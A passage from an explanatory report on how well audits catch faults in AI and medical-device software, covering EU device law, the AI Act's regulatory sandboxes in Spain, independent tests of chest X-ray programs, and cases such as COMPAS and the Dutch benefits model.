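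A product without a published study may have passed a careful audit, because the manufacturer can show the notified body evidence that it keeps confidential. Device law requires a public summary of that evidence only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most software that reads scans. Some of the products may have had no outside audit, because the previous device law let manufacturers assess low-risk devices themselves. The surveys therefore measure what a hospital or patient can check, not how well notified bodies audit.

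Independent tests show how much certified products can differ. In 2023 Louis Plesner and colleagues tested four commercial programs on chest X-rays of 2,040 patients in Denmark. The programs detected between 63 and 90 per cent of collapsed lungs. Some of this difference comes from the thresholds the companies had chosen, but a hospital still cannot tell from a CE mark alone where its program falls in this range.

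### Trials under the Act itself

The most direct evidence would come from trial assessments against the Act's requirements, but little of it is public. Article 53 (57) provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Spain's government, which started early, selected twelve high-risk systems for a sandbox in April 2025, and in December its AI supervisory agency published sixteen guides that drew on the work.

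The guides should help providers prepare their risk management and technical documentation. They do not record how many of the twelve systems would have passed an audit or which faults were most common, the information an auditor would most want.

Later sandboxes may not fill this gap. Under the adopted Act, a company can get an exit report on what it did in the sandbox and what the authority learned. Notified bodies must take the report into account to speed up a later audit. But the authority may publish the report only if the company agrees, and a company whose system did badly has little reason to agree.

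### Who found the faults

Auditors and outsiders have tended to find different kinds of fault.

| How the fault came to light | Examples |
|---|---|
| An auditor found it | A calibration program that did not log engineers' choices; passport photo software that the agency could not check; police forecasts that nobody had checked for bias |
| Someone else found it after an official check | Industrial silicone in PIP breast implants; potential breaches of New York's law that the city had missed |
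| Someone else found it where no law required an outside audit | False alarms about Black defendants in COMPAS; missed sepsis cases in the Epic model; a US healthcare program that underestimated Black patients' needs; nationality as a risk factor in Dutch benefit checks |

The auditors mostly found missing precautions, while outsiders more often found that a system's results were wrong or unfair. One reason is that the outsiders had separate information about what happened to people. ProPublica, for example, could check whether defendants had been arrested again. The Dutch auditors worked mainly from documents and interviews, which can show that nobody has tested for bias but not whether the system is biased.

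This comparison probably makes audits look less effective than they are. Scandals attract attention, but a company that fixes a fault after an internal audit has little reason to announce it. Organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, as Verma and colleagues note, so nobody knows how many harmful systems auditors have stopped.

Auditors can detect some unfair results without outcome data. From 2013 to 2020, the Dutch benefits office used a model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. *Algoritmes getoetst* recounts that the data protection authority found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory. An auditor who had read the list of inputs could have questioned that use years earlier.
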